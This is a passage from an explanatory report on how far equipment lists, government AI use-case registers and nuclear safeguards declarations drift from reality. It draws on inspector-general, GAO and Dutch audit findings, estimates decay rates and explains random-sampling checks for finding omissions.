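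## How far equipment records drift from reality

The best evidence on how well honest organisations keep track of what they have comes from audits of laptops, phones and servers, because auditors can physically check for them. Most of the public audits come from US federal agencies, whose inspectors general (internal watchdogs) publish their findings. The auditors mostly find wrong or missing details in the records of equipment that still exists, but some equipment has disappeared and some was never recorded.

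### The National Archives and the tax agency

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) looks after the US government's historical records. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined more than 25,000 entries from the system that tracks the agency's IT equipment. It found that 78 percent named no user and over 2,500 had no asset tag, the unique number that links a device to its entry. Some devices were still listed under people who had left the agency.

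The inspectors traced these problems to a contractor's handover in 2022. The contractor had kept the equipment list in its own copy of the software, and when its work ended, it gave NARA an incomplete and inaccurate export. NARA loaded the data without checking it promptly. Staff have since counted equipment, surveyed employees and recorded tags when they replaced devices, but the inspectors still found the list unreliable about three years after the handover.

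The inspectors reviewed data and interviewed staff but did not count devices, so their figures measure how much information is missing, not how many computers are missing. A blank user field can also be correct, because a spare device has no user. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 1,671 of the 6,460 listed devices had no user, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and auditors found storage rooms full of unused equipment. But spare devices are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 78 percent.

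The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had to recover more than 32,000 devices when about 22,000 employees left between April and July 2025. According to a MeriTalk (2026) report on an audit by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS still listed 1,308 of the devices, or 4 percent, as unreturned in November 2025. After months of asking managers and searching IT offices and depots, it found 714 of them. By April 2026 it had not found the other 594, just under 2 percent of the total, and in May it recorded them as lost.

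More than half of the devices that appeared to be missing were found when someone looked for them. Some managers had collected equipment without passing it to the local IT office. Some IT offices had not sent it on to a depot or updated the list, and depot staff did not always record what arrived. The IRS had set no deadline for returning equipment, and employees who kept it faced no consequences.

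### Audits that looked for the equipment

Older audits checked both whether listed items could be found and whether items found on site were listed. For TIGTA's *Weaknesses in Asset Management Controls Leave Information Technology Assets Vulnerable to Loss* (2013), auditors visited two IRS sites and chose 146 items from a list of 47,857. For 34 of them, they could find neither the item nor a proper record of what had happened to it. They also chose 96 items they saw on the premises, of which 12 or 13 were not on the list (the audit gives both figures). The auditors chose the items by judgement rather than at random, so the results can't be extended to the whole IRS.

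The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks Effective Internal Controls for Oversight of Accountable Personal Property* (2016) examined a random sample of 312 items from the Federal Aviation Administration's list of 257,564. The auditors could not find 32 of them, and 76 had wrong or incomplete entries. They estimated that, across the whole list, about 15,000 items (6 percent) could not be located and 36,000 entries (14 percent) were faulty. These percentages are lower than the sample's because expensive items were more likely to be selected, which the estimates have to correct for. The auditors gave margins of error below half a percent, which looks too small for a sample of this size, so the totals are best treated as rough.

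Much of the FAA's missing equipment was probably gone for innocent reasons. The agency's list included more than 20,000 computers made in 2006 or earlier, although the FAA normally replaced computers after three or four years. About 6,600 computers were still listed as active after the agency had traded them in to Dell.

A list can also make equipment look lost when it isn't. In 2017 the IRS confirmed the existence of 90.6 percent of its 250,520 main devices, short of its target of 95 percent. TIGTA's *Management Controls Should Be Strengthened to Improve Hardware Asset Inventory Reliability* (2018) reports that auditors accounted for 54 of 130 devices that the IRS had failed to confirm or had listed as missing or lost. One "lost" server was plugged in and working in its listed room. The IRS thought a faulty network connection had hidden it from the scanning software.

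### Errors soon after a full count

The Department of Veterans Affairs counted its IT equipment nationwide in 2007 and at first could not find about 79,000 items. By May 2008, about 62,800 were still missing. Officials thought staff had disposed of many of them without recording it, but they could no longer tell whether any had been stolen. About 9,800 of the missing items could have held sensitive information.

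GAO's *Continued Action Needed to Reduce IT Equipment Losses and Correct Control Weaknesses* (2008) tested the lists again at four sites, one to five months after the count. GAO first removed items the department already knew were missing, so an accurate list should have had almost no errors. In random samples of the remaining items, the estimated share missing was 1 percent in the Seattle area, 3 percent in Boston, 6 percent in north Texas and 12 percent at headquarters. Depending on the site, the lists gave the wrong location for 14 to 46 percent of items.

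With the decay model from earlier, these figures give rough values for λ, the yearly rate at which entries go wrong. Suppose that every entry was right when the count finished and GAO checked it three months later. The 12 percent missing at headquarters would then mean

λ = -ln(0.88) / 0.25 ≈ 0.5 a year,

while the 1 percent in the Seattle area would mean about 0.04. But the same calculation for locations in north Texas, where 46 percent were wrong, gives about 2.5. The average device would have had to move every five months. That seems too often for hospital computers, so many locations were probably already wrong on the day the count ended. Some of the missing items may also have been missing then, in which case 0.5 is too high.

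The main results of the physical audits are:

| Audit | Listed items not found | Items found but not listed | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs, 2008 | 1–12%, depending on site | No estimate | 14–46%, depending on site |
| IRS, 2013 | 34 of 146 | 12 or 13 of 96 | No separate figure |
| FAA, 2016 | About 6% | 24 of 270 | No separate figure |
| IRS, 2018 | Sample included known missing items | 5 of 102 | 146 of 232 |
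| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024 | No figure | No figure | 666 of 980 |

The last row comes from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Information Technology Asset Management*. The IRS location figure is probably too high for its equipment in general, because more than half of the sampled devices were ones the agency had already failed to confirm. But GAO measured both location errors and missing equipment at the four Veterans Affairs sites, and location errors were more common at all of them. An inventory can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how much an organisation owns but unreliable for finding a particular item.

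### Surveys and the 80 percent claim

Private companies rarely publish such audits, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys. Many companies keep a *configuration management database*, which lists their hardware, software and services and how these depend on one another. In a 2024 YouGov survey, 56 percent of companies said that theirs was at most 85 percent accurate, according to BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost*. The survey was done for Oomnitza, which sells software for managing IT equipment, and BetaNews does not give the number of respondents. Any respondent who had never compared the database with the equipment would also have had to guess how accurate it was.

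The survey mentioned earlier, in which 82 percent of organisations had found unknown AI agents, has similar weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Forty-one percent of respondents had found unknown agents several times. Unknown agents were most often found in internal scripts and automation.

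The Alliance argues that these discoveries contradict the 68 percent who were confident that they could see their agents. Since 82 percent found unknown agents, at least half of the respondents must have been confident and also found some. But an organisation with good search tools has reason to be confident and will also find unknown agents, while one that never searches will find none. The survey also counted organisations rather than agents, so a company that found one forgotten script counts the same as one that found 500. It supports the view that unlisted agents are common, but it doesn't measure what share of agents is unlisted.

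People who sell or write about configuration databases often say that 80 percent of them fail, and usually credit the research firm Gartner, but the wording varies. The software company Atlassian attributes to Gartner the claim that 80 percent of such projects "add no value to the business". The consultancy Devoteam says that 70 to 80 percent of organisations fail to build a proper database. An online guide called *Configuration Management Database (CMDB)* uses both "add no business value" and "fail" for the same 80 percent, and none of the three sources cites a study.

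One similar figure does have a source. Proactivanet's *CMDB ITIL* (2018) quotes a numbered Gartner document, which predicted that by 2022 only 25 percent of IT managers using conventional methods would succeed with their databases, compared with 90 percent of those who followed a formal process for managing equipment and its configuration. The prediction did not measure actual failures. *Build and Maintain a Valuable CMDB by Adopting a Product Management Mindset*, by the Gartner analyst Lichucki (2024), called the databases "often attempted but rarely effective", but its summary gives no percentage. The 80 percent claim therefore has no identifiable study behind it. Even if it were true, it would not be an error rate, because a company can keep an accurate database that nobody uses.

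### Why records go wrong

Employee departures cause errors in equipment records because several people must each complete a step. The Federal Trade Commission Office of Inspector General's *Final Audit Report of FTC Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) found that the agency's departure records were routinely incomplete because staff worked in separate software modules that did not exchange data. The National Archives and Records Administration was supposed to compare its list of people who had left with its equipment list every month, but nobody did because the written procedures did not mention the task and the agency had not assigned it to a contractor.

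Changing software or contractors can damage thousands of entries at once, as happened in NARA's handover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed its errors partly on a software change and office moves. The FAA changed systems in 2006 and still had not cleaned up the old entries eight years later.

New equipment can also go unrecorded for months. The Federal Reserve Board left 677 laptops, worth over $1.4 million, off its inventory for eight months while they sat in storage, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory* (2026). Responsibility for unassigned laptops was split among several divisions.

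Many errors persist because nobody has both the duty and the means to correct them. At the FAA, 41 accounting units with 1,997 items had no custodian. Two others each had more than 13,000 items, spread over several sites, and only one custodian. Custodians did this work on top of their main jobs, and their supervisors did not assess how well they did it. Auditors could not find 13 of 95 items at one of the two large units, only months after its latest full count.

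The IRS had particular trouble with shared equipment. Managers told auditors that no one wanted to be responsible for a device that everyone used. The office that ran the yearly count had also stopped sending one department its list of unconfirmed devices, because the department had not responded in recent years. The auditors estimated that this department may have held up to 92 percent of all unconfirmed devices. Gartner's *3 Steps to Improve Your CMDB for Enhanced Service Delivery* (Williams, 2024) likewise lists gaps in data ownership and in the checking of changes among the problems IT managers need to fix.

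Inconsistent identifiers can make accurate entries useless. IRS auditors found 12 servers on a pallet, and none seemed to be in the inventory. Staff later discovered that they had listed the servers by the manufacturer's service tags instead of by serial number. By then, the agency had wrongly reported five of them as lost.

### What reduced the errors

Few of the agencies measured their error rates before and after a change, so the evidence on remedies is weaker than the evidence on causes. One useful comparison comes from the IRS, which used a weekly report to find personally assigned devices with no user listed. Only 100 of the 75,409 entries for personally assigned devices, or 0.13 percent, were blank. Shared devices had to have a contact person, but the agency described no similar check for them, and 9.4 percent of their entries were blank. The weekly report and reluctance to take responsibility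 for shared devices probably each explain some of the difference. Neither rate counts entries that listed the wrong person.

Listing a contact person for each device helps staff find it even when the recorded location is wrong. The IRS estimated that its staff could find 40 to 50 percent of missing devices by calling or emailing the listed contact. Extra staff made less difference. In Ogden, Utah, five people found 79 percent of the 2,317 devices that the IRS had not yet confirmed that year, while in Lanham, Maryland, six people found 8 percent of 4,377. The sites may have had different equipment, and auditors also found that some officials had given their staff no instructions for the search.

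The IRS also let employees confirm their own devices online. When auditors contacted the holders of 38 confirmed devices, 37 had the right one. The remaining employee had confirmed the same device three times, then said they had never had it. Users only had to confirm the details shown on the form, so they could easily agree without looking. Managers who only have to confirm last year's entries in an AI inventory could easily make the same mistake. Having them enter the current model version would be a better check.

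The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to reconcile its records by counting the equipment in storerooms and shared workspaces and comparing the list of devices in use with the results of network discovery tools. The inspectors accepted this as sufficient in 2026 but gave no new error rate to compare with the earlier 666 out of 980. At the FAA, scanning software already confirmed more than 50,000 devices, but it could not correct the official list automatically because the two were not connected.

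### How far laptops are a guide to AI systems

An inventory of AI systems will probably omit more than an inventory of laptops. Buying a laptop creates an order, an invoice and a delivery record, yet the FAA's auditors found that 9 percent of the items they picked out on site were missing from the inventory. Home-made agents and copies of open-weight models can exist without any of these records.

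However, AI systems that run through an outside provider may be easier to track than laptops. A log of calls to a hosted model can show which deployments are active, though not what they are for, whereas finding a laptop in a cupboard requires someone to look inside.

Employee departures may also matter more for AI than for equipment. A laptop that a former employee keeps at home usually stops doing the organisation's work, whereas an agent can keep running with its old permissions. The IRS had a related problem with employees who used their own phones for work. Of 52 who left between February and July 2025, 23 still had access when TIGTA alerted the agency on October 1. The IRS removed their access the next day and provided evidence that none of them had used it. Only 21 percent of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring AI agents.

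Audits of how agencies list IT systems or unfamiliar devices are a closer comparison. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the Environmental Protection Agency had no documented procedure for checking whether its inventory of IT systems was complete and accurate. Separately, 23 agencies had until September 30, 2024 to list their internet-connected devices, such as sensors and smart speakers. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024) found that three of them expected to finish late and six could give no date. Several completed their first lists only in spring 2026, and three large departments (Health and Human Services, Labor, and Veterans Affairs) still had not. An organisation can therefore take years to produce a first list of a new kind of item, whether or not that list is accurate.

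The equipment audits may also make typical records look worse than they are, because auditors tend to go where they expect trouble. The nuclear regulator's inspectors were following up allegations, and GAO returned to Veterans Affairs after laptop thefts and two earlier critical audits. At the department's site in the Seattle area, GAO found 1 percent of items missing and 14 percent of recorded locations wrong. It judged that the site's controls for ensuring that listed equipment existed were effective, so a well-run organisation can evidently keep that part of a list accurate.

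A direct test would check an organisation's AI inventory in both directions. Auditors would choose entries at random and check that each system exists and that its owner, version and purpose are correct. About 140 entries would be enough to measure an error rate of around 10 percent to within five percentage points. The auditors would then choose systems at random from network logs, payment records and laptop scans, and look for them in the inventory. Purchased products, agents built in-house and stored copies of weights would need separate samples, since their error rates are likely to differ.

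To measure decay, the auditors would check the same entries immediately after an update and again three months later, with nobody correcting the list in between. If 95 percent were right at first and 84 percent of the full sample were still right at the second check, then

λ = ln(0.95 / 0.84) / 0.25 ≈ 0.5 a year.

The first check is essential because it separates entries that became wrong from those that were wrong from the start. GAO could not make that distinction at Veterans Affairs. The figure for omissions would still be a minimum, since some models leave no trace to sample.

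## How accurate government AI registers are

Laws in several countries now require public bodies to list their AI systems, but that doesn't guarantee the lists are accurate. Most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from the United States, where GAO has audited several agencies' inventories and researchers have compared the yearly releases. Nobody appears to have tested a government AI register as auditors test equipment lists, by drawing a random sample of the systems in use and checking that each one is listed.

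### Audits of US agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI inventories that 20 large civilian agencies compiled for fiscal year 2022. The inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and another three agencies reported none. Only five of the 20 agencies gave full information about every use. The other 15 left out required details, such as a use's stage of development, or entered wrong ones. Two agencies listed software that they later decided was not AI. The Department of Homeland Security responded to the audit by sending GAO its 2023 inventory, which still had gaps.

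GAO compared the entries with the reporting instructions, so its result measures the quality of the entries, not the number of missing systems. The result also groups an agency with one faulty entry with an agency that has hundreds.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one agency, the IRS, in more depth. The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, and GAO found faults in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10 percent lacked a status or a stage of development. GAO also thought that some entries combined several uses. For example, the IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since begun using it to choose taxpayers for ordinary audits. All three uses shared one entry. IRS officials replied that one entry was enough because the goal was similar each time. On this point, GAO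 and the IRS disagree only about what counts as one use, but the answer changes how many uses the IRS appears to have.

The auditors also looked for missing uses by reading documents and interviewing officials. They found that the IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they had not known that the company used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several purchased tools that gather information online to build cases. Officials responsible for the missing uses knew about the rules for AI but did not realise they covered tools under contract. The investigators said they might also have omitted tools to avoid revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. They now plan to add seven uses. About 80 percent of the listed uses involved a contract, yet as of May 2025 the procurement office had not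 searched its existing contracts for AI.

The team that runs the inventory lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025 and stopped reviewing entries for quality. It began accepting entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. This was sensible for such a small team, since it at least learned that each system existed. But an auditor who judged the inventory by its blank fields would conclude that it had become worse.

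The dates in the IRS's AI inventory give a rough idea of how incomplete it used to be. When the IRS first reported in August 2022, it listed ten uses but had already started another 43 that it did not list until 2023 or later. By the standards of the later inventories, the first list covered at most 10 of 53 uses, or 19 percent. Some of the 43 may not have been reportable in 2022, because the rules on what to include changed and agencies could withhold sensitive uses and some research from the public. Delays continued after the first list. Another 27 uses reached the inventory several months after work on them began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. A project to spot possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022 and first appeared in the inventory in June 2025.

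The Small Business Administration (SBA), which helps small companies with loans and advice, did not publish an inventory until March 12, 2026, six weeks after that year's deadline and more than five years after the first order telling agencies to publish one. The SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. But according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, it believed from 2021 to 2023 that it had nothing to report, and it had not asked anyone outside its IT office.

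In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses and announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December. It did not, and officials could not tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left without documenting their decisions. The inventory it eventually published contains seven uses with operational dates in 2025, although officials said none had end users yet. For five years, outsiders could not tell whether the SBA used no AI or had not looked for it.

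### Following a use from one release to the next

Even a published entry can be hard to find again a year later. Das and colleagues tried to trace individual uses through the federal inventory's 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. The public 2024 file has no identification numbers. The 2023 and 2025 files use different formats for their identification numbers, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no number.

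The researchers therefore relied mainly on titles. Within each agency, they accepted pairs of entries with the same title, provided that no other entry could also match. They also accepted pairs in which one long title formed the beginning of the other. A program then compared the remaining entries and gave each pair a score:

S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau.

Each term is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar the two entries are in that respect. (A bureau is an office within an agency.) For example, the program compared a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" from 2024 with a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" from 2025. The titles scored 0.51 and the descriptions 0.18. If the bureaus matched exactly, the total was

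0.72 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.48.

This score was just high enough for the lead researcher to review the pair, and he decided they were not the same use. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored only slightly higher, at 0.51, and he accepted them as the same use. The score was used to select candidate pairs, and a person decided whether they matched.

The fixed rules produced 1,162 links between 2024 and 2025, and the review added 170, for a total of 1,332. None of these links came from an identification number. The researchers could follow only 150 uses through all three releases.

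That leaves 801 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 with no match in 2025, and 2,279 of the 3,611 from 2025 with no match in 2024. These counts don't reliably show how many uses agencies ended or started. An agency may have renamed a use, merged it with another, split it or moved it to a different office, and the matching rules could miss any of these changes. The rules on what to list also changed. As GAO noted in its IRS audit, agencies had to include every regression model (a standard statistical method for estimating one quantity from others) in 2023 but not in 2024. An agency could therefore drop such a model from its inventory while continuing to use it.

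In 2024, each entry stated whether the use was one of 19 listed commercial tasks. For 2025, OMB moved this information to a separate file, where each agency reports each of 20 common uses just once, so some of the most widely used AI in the government has no entries of its own. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long documents rose from 39 to 87 percent, though the easier form probably explains some of the rise. In the new file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, but the form had no questions about what data any office gives it or who checks the results.

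Persistent identifiers would remove most of the guesswork from tracking AI uses over time. Suppose a benefits office splits use 417 into a tool that sorts claims and another that drafts letters. It would close entry 417, open entries 902 and 903, and record the connection in all three. A reader could then see that the office had split the use rather than dropped it. Das and colleagues recommend public identifiers with explicit links of this kind for every use that an agency renames, merges, splits or moves.

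Identifiers would also connect the inventory with other federal records. In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), Emma Lurie and four co-authors compared the inventory with two kinds of notice that agencies must file for other reasons, one describing collections of records about individuals and the other requesting permission to collect information from the public. These notices may contain evidence of an AI system that uses personal data even if nobody has listed it as AI, so they could help auditors find systems missing from the inventory. But according to Das and colleagues, Lurie's team had trouble following systems across the three sources because the sources lacked persistent identifiers and described systems at different levels of detail. The yearly reporting cycle also made changes over time harder to follow.

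### Entries that change when the system may not have

The linked entries allow an estimate of how fast one fact in an AI inventory goes out of date. Das and colleagues sorted the uses into four stages: before deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. The stage is known in both years for 1,261 of the linked uses, and 802 of them, or 64 percent, had not changed stage. Anyone still relying on the 2024 inventory a year later would have had the wrong stage for the other 36 percent. In the decay model used earlier, this corresponds to

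λ = -ln(0.64) / 1 ≈ 0.45 a year,

which is close to the 0.5 assumed for illustration. An entry contains other facts that can change, so whole entries probably go wrong faster. On the other hand, the two forms defined the stages differently, and some of the apparent changes may be corrections of earlier mistakes.

Agencies also moved systems between risk categories. In 2024 they labelled a use "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if it could seriously affect people. The rules for 2025 merged these labels into a single "high-impact" category, defined by the same kinds of effects. Of 272 linked uses with either old label, 228 became high-impact. The other 44, about one in six, did not, so their agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Only 13 uses with neither old label became high-impact.

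Agencies put 16 of the 44 uses in an intermediate category, for uses that they would normally presume to be high-impact but have decided are not. They must give a written reason for this decision. They classified the other 28 as "not high-impact", which requires no written reason, and gave no explanation for 18 of them. The written reasons were often uninformative. The intermediate category had 110 entries in 2025, including uses that had never had either of the old labels. Agencies justified 109 of them with 69 different texts, and the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. Within that department, the Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

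Some of these changes may have been right, since an agency could have been too cautious in 2024. But unless the agency gives a reason specific to the system, a reader cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or tried to avoid extra duties. Das and colleagues want an agency to state the old and new categories, the office responsible and the evidence it considered whenever a use enters or leaves a high-risk category. It should also say whether the system, the criteria or only the record has changed.

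Whether answers were added or removed between 2024 and 2025 depended more on the agency than on the system. Das and colleagues examined four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years. The Justice Department added 89 percent of the new answers, while the Department of Veterans Affairs removed 84 percent of those that disappeared. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and social history. It also disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left these fields blank, although nothing in the inventory indicates that the system had changed.

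Counting blank answers can also overstate how informative an inventory is. Agencies left 58 percent of required answers about demographic variables blank in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, but the number of entries that named any such variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Many agencies had filled the field with a general assurance, for example that they complied with federal law.

Each release replaces the one before, so readers have to find and compare the old files themselves to notice any of this. Agencies also revise their entries between releases. Veterans Affairs filled in most of its missing answers on risk management after a deadline in April 2026, and moved the remaining uses to categories that did not require those answers. OMB's combined file did not show which blanks were awaiting an update and which were unanswered. A versioned register would keep the old answers visible with their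 dates and log every change to the questions.

### Long forms and short forms

Comparing blank fields between countries is even less informative, because governments ask different questions. Das and Guha assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries and compared the registers on 23 subjects. Every register included the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the American inventory had a question about how people could appeal, and only the Dutch and American ones had questions about risks.

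The American form covered 21 of the 23 subjects, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9 percent of the fields that applied, the lowest rate of any register. Argentina's form covered five subjects, and every entry was complete. The average American entry still contained about 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. A government could raise its completion rate to 100 percent by removing the questions its agencies find difficult.

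Das and Guha distinguish fields that a register lacks from fields that agencies leave blank. Lawmakers or register designers have to add the missing fields, while getting agencies to fill in the blank ones requires better enforcement or more staff. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, and found that the entries described technical abilities and efficiency but contained little about staff training, human judgement or how officials dealt with uncertainty. Completing every existing field would not necessarily supply that information. Canada plans to replace this register with a second version by the end of 2026, and unless it keeps the old entries and identifiers, researchers will again have to match systems by name.

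### Systems that never reached the register

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) provides the clearest figures on systems missing from a register. The court asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and all 70 replied (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the full Dutch report). They declared 433 systems, but only 5 percent of these, about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register.

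The organisations had not necessarily broken the rules in the other 95 percent of cases. Some systems did not have to be in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, and 167 of the 433 were still experiments. A fairer comparison is with the 120 systems in use at the time. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, the register covered less than a fifth. The auditors also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, so a register that concentrates on high-risk systems could miss some of the systems that most need to be in it.

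The count of 433 systems is a minimum, because the auditors relied on what each organisation knew and chose to declare. They did not count military and intelligence systems, or employees' occasional use of programs such as ChatGPT (NL Times, 2024). The Dutch register has grown since then, but it is unclear how many of the missing systems it now includes.

California made a more obvious mistake. A 2023 law requires its technology department to report every year on all "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy (California Department of Technology, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report*, 2026). For the first report, the agencies declared none. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar algorithms in the state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate made little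 sense if the state had no such algorithms.

In June 2026 California acknowledged that it was using six high-risk AI systems. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that they included tools to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, detect fraudulent unemployment claims and supervise university students' exams remotely. Some were already in use when the state had earlier reported none. The state also found one system in development and one abandoned trial, according to Hoodline (2026). This time, officials had checked agencies' answers in follow-up meetings and let agencies correct their earlier answers.

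The second report still used the legal definition from 2023, so a change of definition can't explain the difference. More likely, agencies had misunderstood the question or had not looked carefully, and the meetings helped. The second count shows that the first was wrong, but six may also be wrong, because the same agencies supplied the answers both times.

Outsiders have found omissions too. A student research poster, Fu (2023), surveyed public information about 239 US federal agencies and identified 753 uses of AI at 87 of them. Of these uses, 182 belonged to four agencies that had submitted inventories but were missing from AI.gov, the government's AI website, including 117 at the Department of Energy. Some or all of the 182 could have been in the agencies' own inventories, so the omissions may have arisen when officials combined the lists. A search of this kind can't find uses that an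 agency has never mentioned in public.

### What would measure completeness

What an audit can detect depends on what the auditors compare the register with:

| Audit or study | Compared the register with | Could detect |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2023 | Reporting instructions | Blank or wrong fields |
| GAO on the IRS, 2026 | Instructions, documents and interviews | Blank or wrong fields, and some missing systems |
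| Das and colleagues | Other years' releases | Changes in questions, categories and answers |
| Das and Guha | Other registers and catalogues | Questions not asked or not answered, and differences in coverage |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | What organisations told auditors | Declared systems missing from the register |
| California's second count | Corrected answers from agencies | Systems missing from the first count |

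Of these, only the Dutch audit gives an omission rate for a whole government, and that rate excludes any system the organisations did not declare. GAO found omissions at the IRS, but it didn't select a random sample, so they don't show what share of the agency's AI is missing.

Auditors could measure a register's accuracy better if they first decided which systems ought to be on it. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory and published 49, or 46 percent. Most of the omissions could be lawful, so the public list might still include nearly all the uses that the law requires the IRS to publish. Auditors with access to the internal inventory should calculate the published share of all uses, which shows how much the public can learn, and the published share of uses that the law requires the agency to publish, which shows whether it has complied. OMB's *2024 Guidance for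 AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) also required agencies to submit figures on uses that they did not have to list individually, and those figures would help to explain the difference.

Contracts could then serve as the independent source. GAO recommends that the IRS search its existing contracts, and auditors could also estimate an error rate from a random sample of them. Suppose auditors read 300 contracts and find 40 that involve AI that belongs in the inventory. If 28 of the 40 are listed, the inventory is about 70 percent complete for AI under contract, give or take 14 percentage points. To reduce the margin to five points, auditors would need about 320 contracts with reportable AI, so they would have to read about 2,400 contracts in all.

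Searching every contract for terms such as "AI" would be quicker, but IRS procurement officials warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. The ID.me case suggests that auditors would also have to ask some suppliers directly. The IRS already has AI-assisted software that can search the full text of its contracts, and could use it to choose which ones people read. To estimate what the software misses, auditors would still have to read a random sample of the contracts it rejected.

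Contracts leave out tools that employees build themselves or use for free, but an agency's published writing may provide a check on these. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text in government documents, which can reveal that an office regularly uses a language model even if it has never declared one. This method cannot detect a model that ranks benefit claims or recognises faces, and the text alone doesn't reliably identify the product that produced it. Inventories and procurement records give more reliable and detailed information about the systems they cover. But if many of an agency's documents showed clear signs of AI writing and its inventory contained no writing tool, auditors would know which office to question first.

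## Whether arms inspectors found what states left out

Carelessness and confusion explain many gaps in equipment lists and government registers, but under a treaty, whoever supplies the list may be lying. Arms inspectors have the most experience with this problem, having checked governments' declarations for more than 50 years. They have usually been able to tell whether declared items were there. They have been much worse at finding what a state left out, and several times learned of it only after the state had lost a war or changed its government.

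### Correctness and completeness

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while its other members promise never to make any. Those members must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much uranium and plutonium they have and where they keep it. IAEA inspectors then judge whether each declaration is correct and complete. It is *correct* if the declared material is there, in the declared form and amount, which covers both existence and record accuracy. It is *complete* if the state has declared everything it had to.

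To check correctness, inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. The operator of each plant draws up a "physical inventory listing". According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the listing gives the type, amount, form and location of all the nuclear material in one area, along with any changes since the last report. Inspectors use these figures to calculate a *material balance*:

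material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts - removals - closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If it has only 127 kg, the balance is

120 + 60 - 50 - 127 = 3 kg.

How worrying the missing 3 kg of plutonium is depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA estimates 8 kg, but critics think its estimates are two to eight times too high, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. If they are right, 3 kg might be enough. Mauricio Baker did this research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI.

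The 3 kg may also be a measurement error. A plant that handles 800 kg a year and measures it to within 1 percent can't distinguish a loss of 8 kg from instrument error. Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact and the video shows that nobody touched it, they can reuse last year's measurement without opening the container. In the decay model used earlier, an intact seal lets inspectors treat λ as zero for that container.

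### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to check every item, so they choose some at random. If a share f of the entries on a list is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is approximately

1 - (1 - f)^n.

If 1 percent of 10,000 declared items are false and inspectors check 300, the chance is

1 - 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks depends mostly on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the length of the list. About 300 checks would also be enough for a list of a million items with 1 percent false. But a cheat needs a certain number of hidden items, not a certain percentage, and on a long list that number can be a tiny share. For a list of 10,000 items, the figures are:

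| False entries | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 |
| 100 | About 295 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A state can make cheating harder to find in a random sample by concentrating it in a few items. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, and the state wants to steal 8 kg. It could empty four cans. Inspectors would have to check about 527 cans to have a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one, but they could do so quickly by tipping each can to feel its weight. Or the state could take 20 grams from each of 400 cans. Inspectors would need to check only about six cans, but with instruments precise enough to detect that 1 percent was missing.

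Baker reports that the IAEA makes rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a theft. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count all the servers and open a few to check that the chips inside match those declared.

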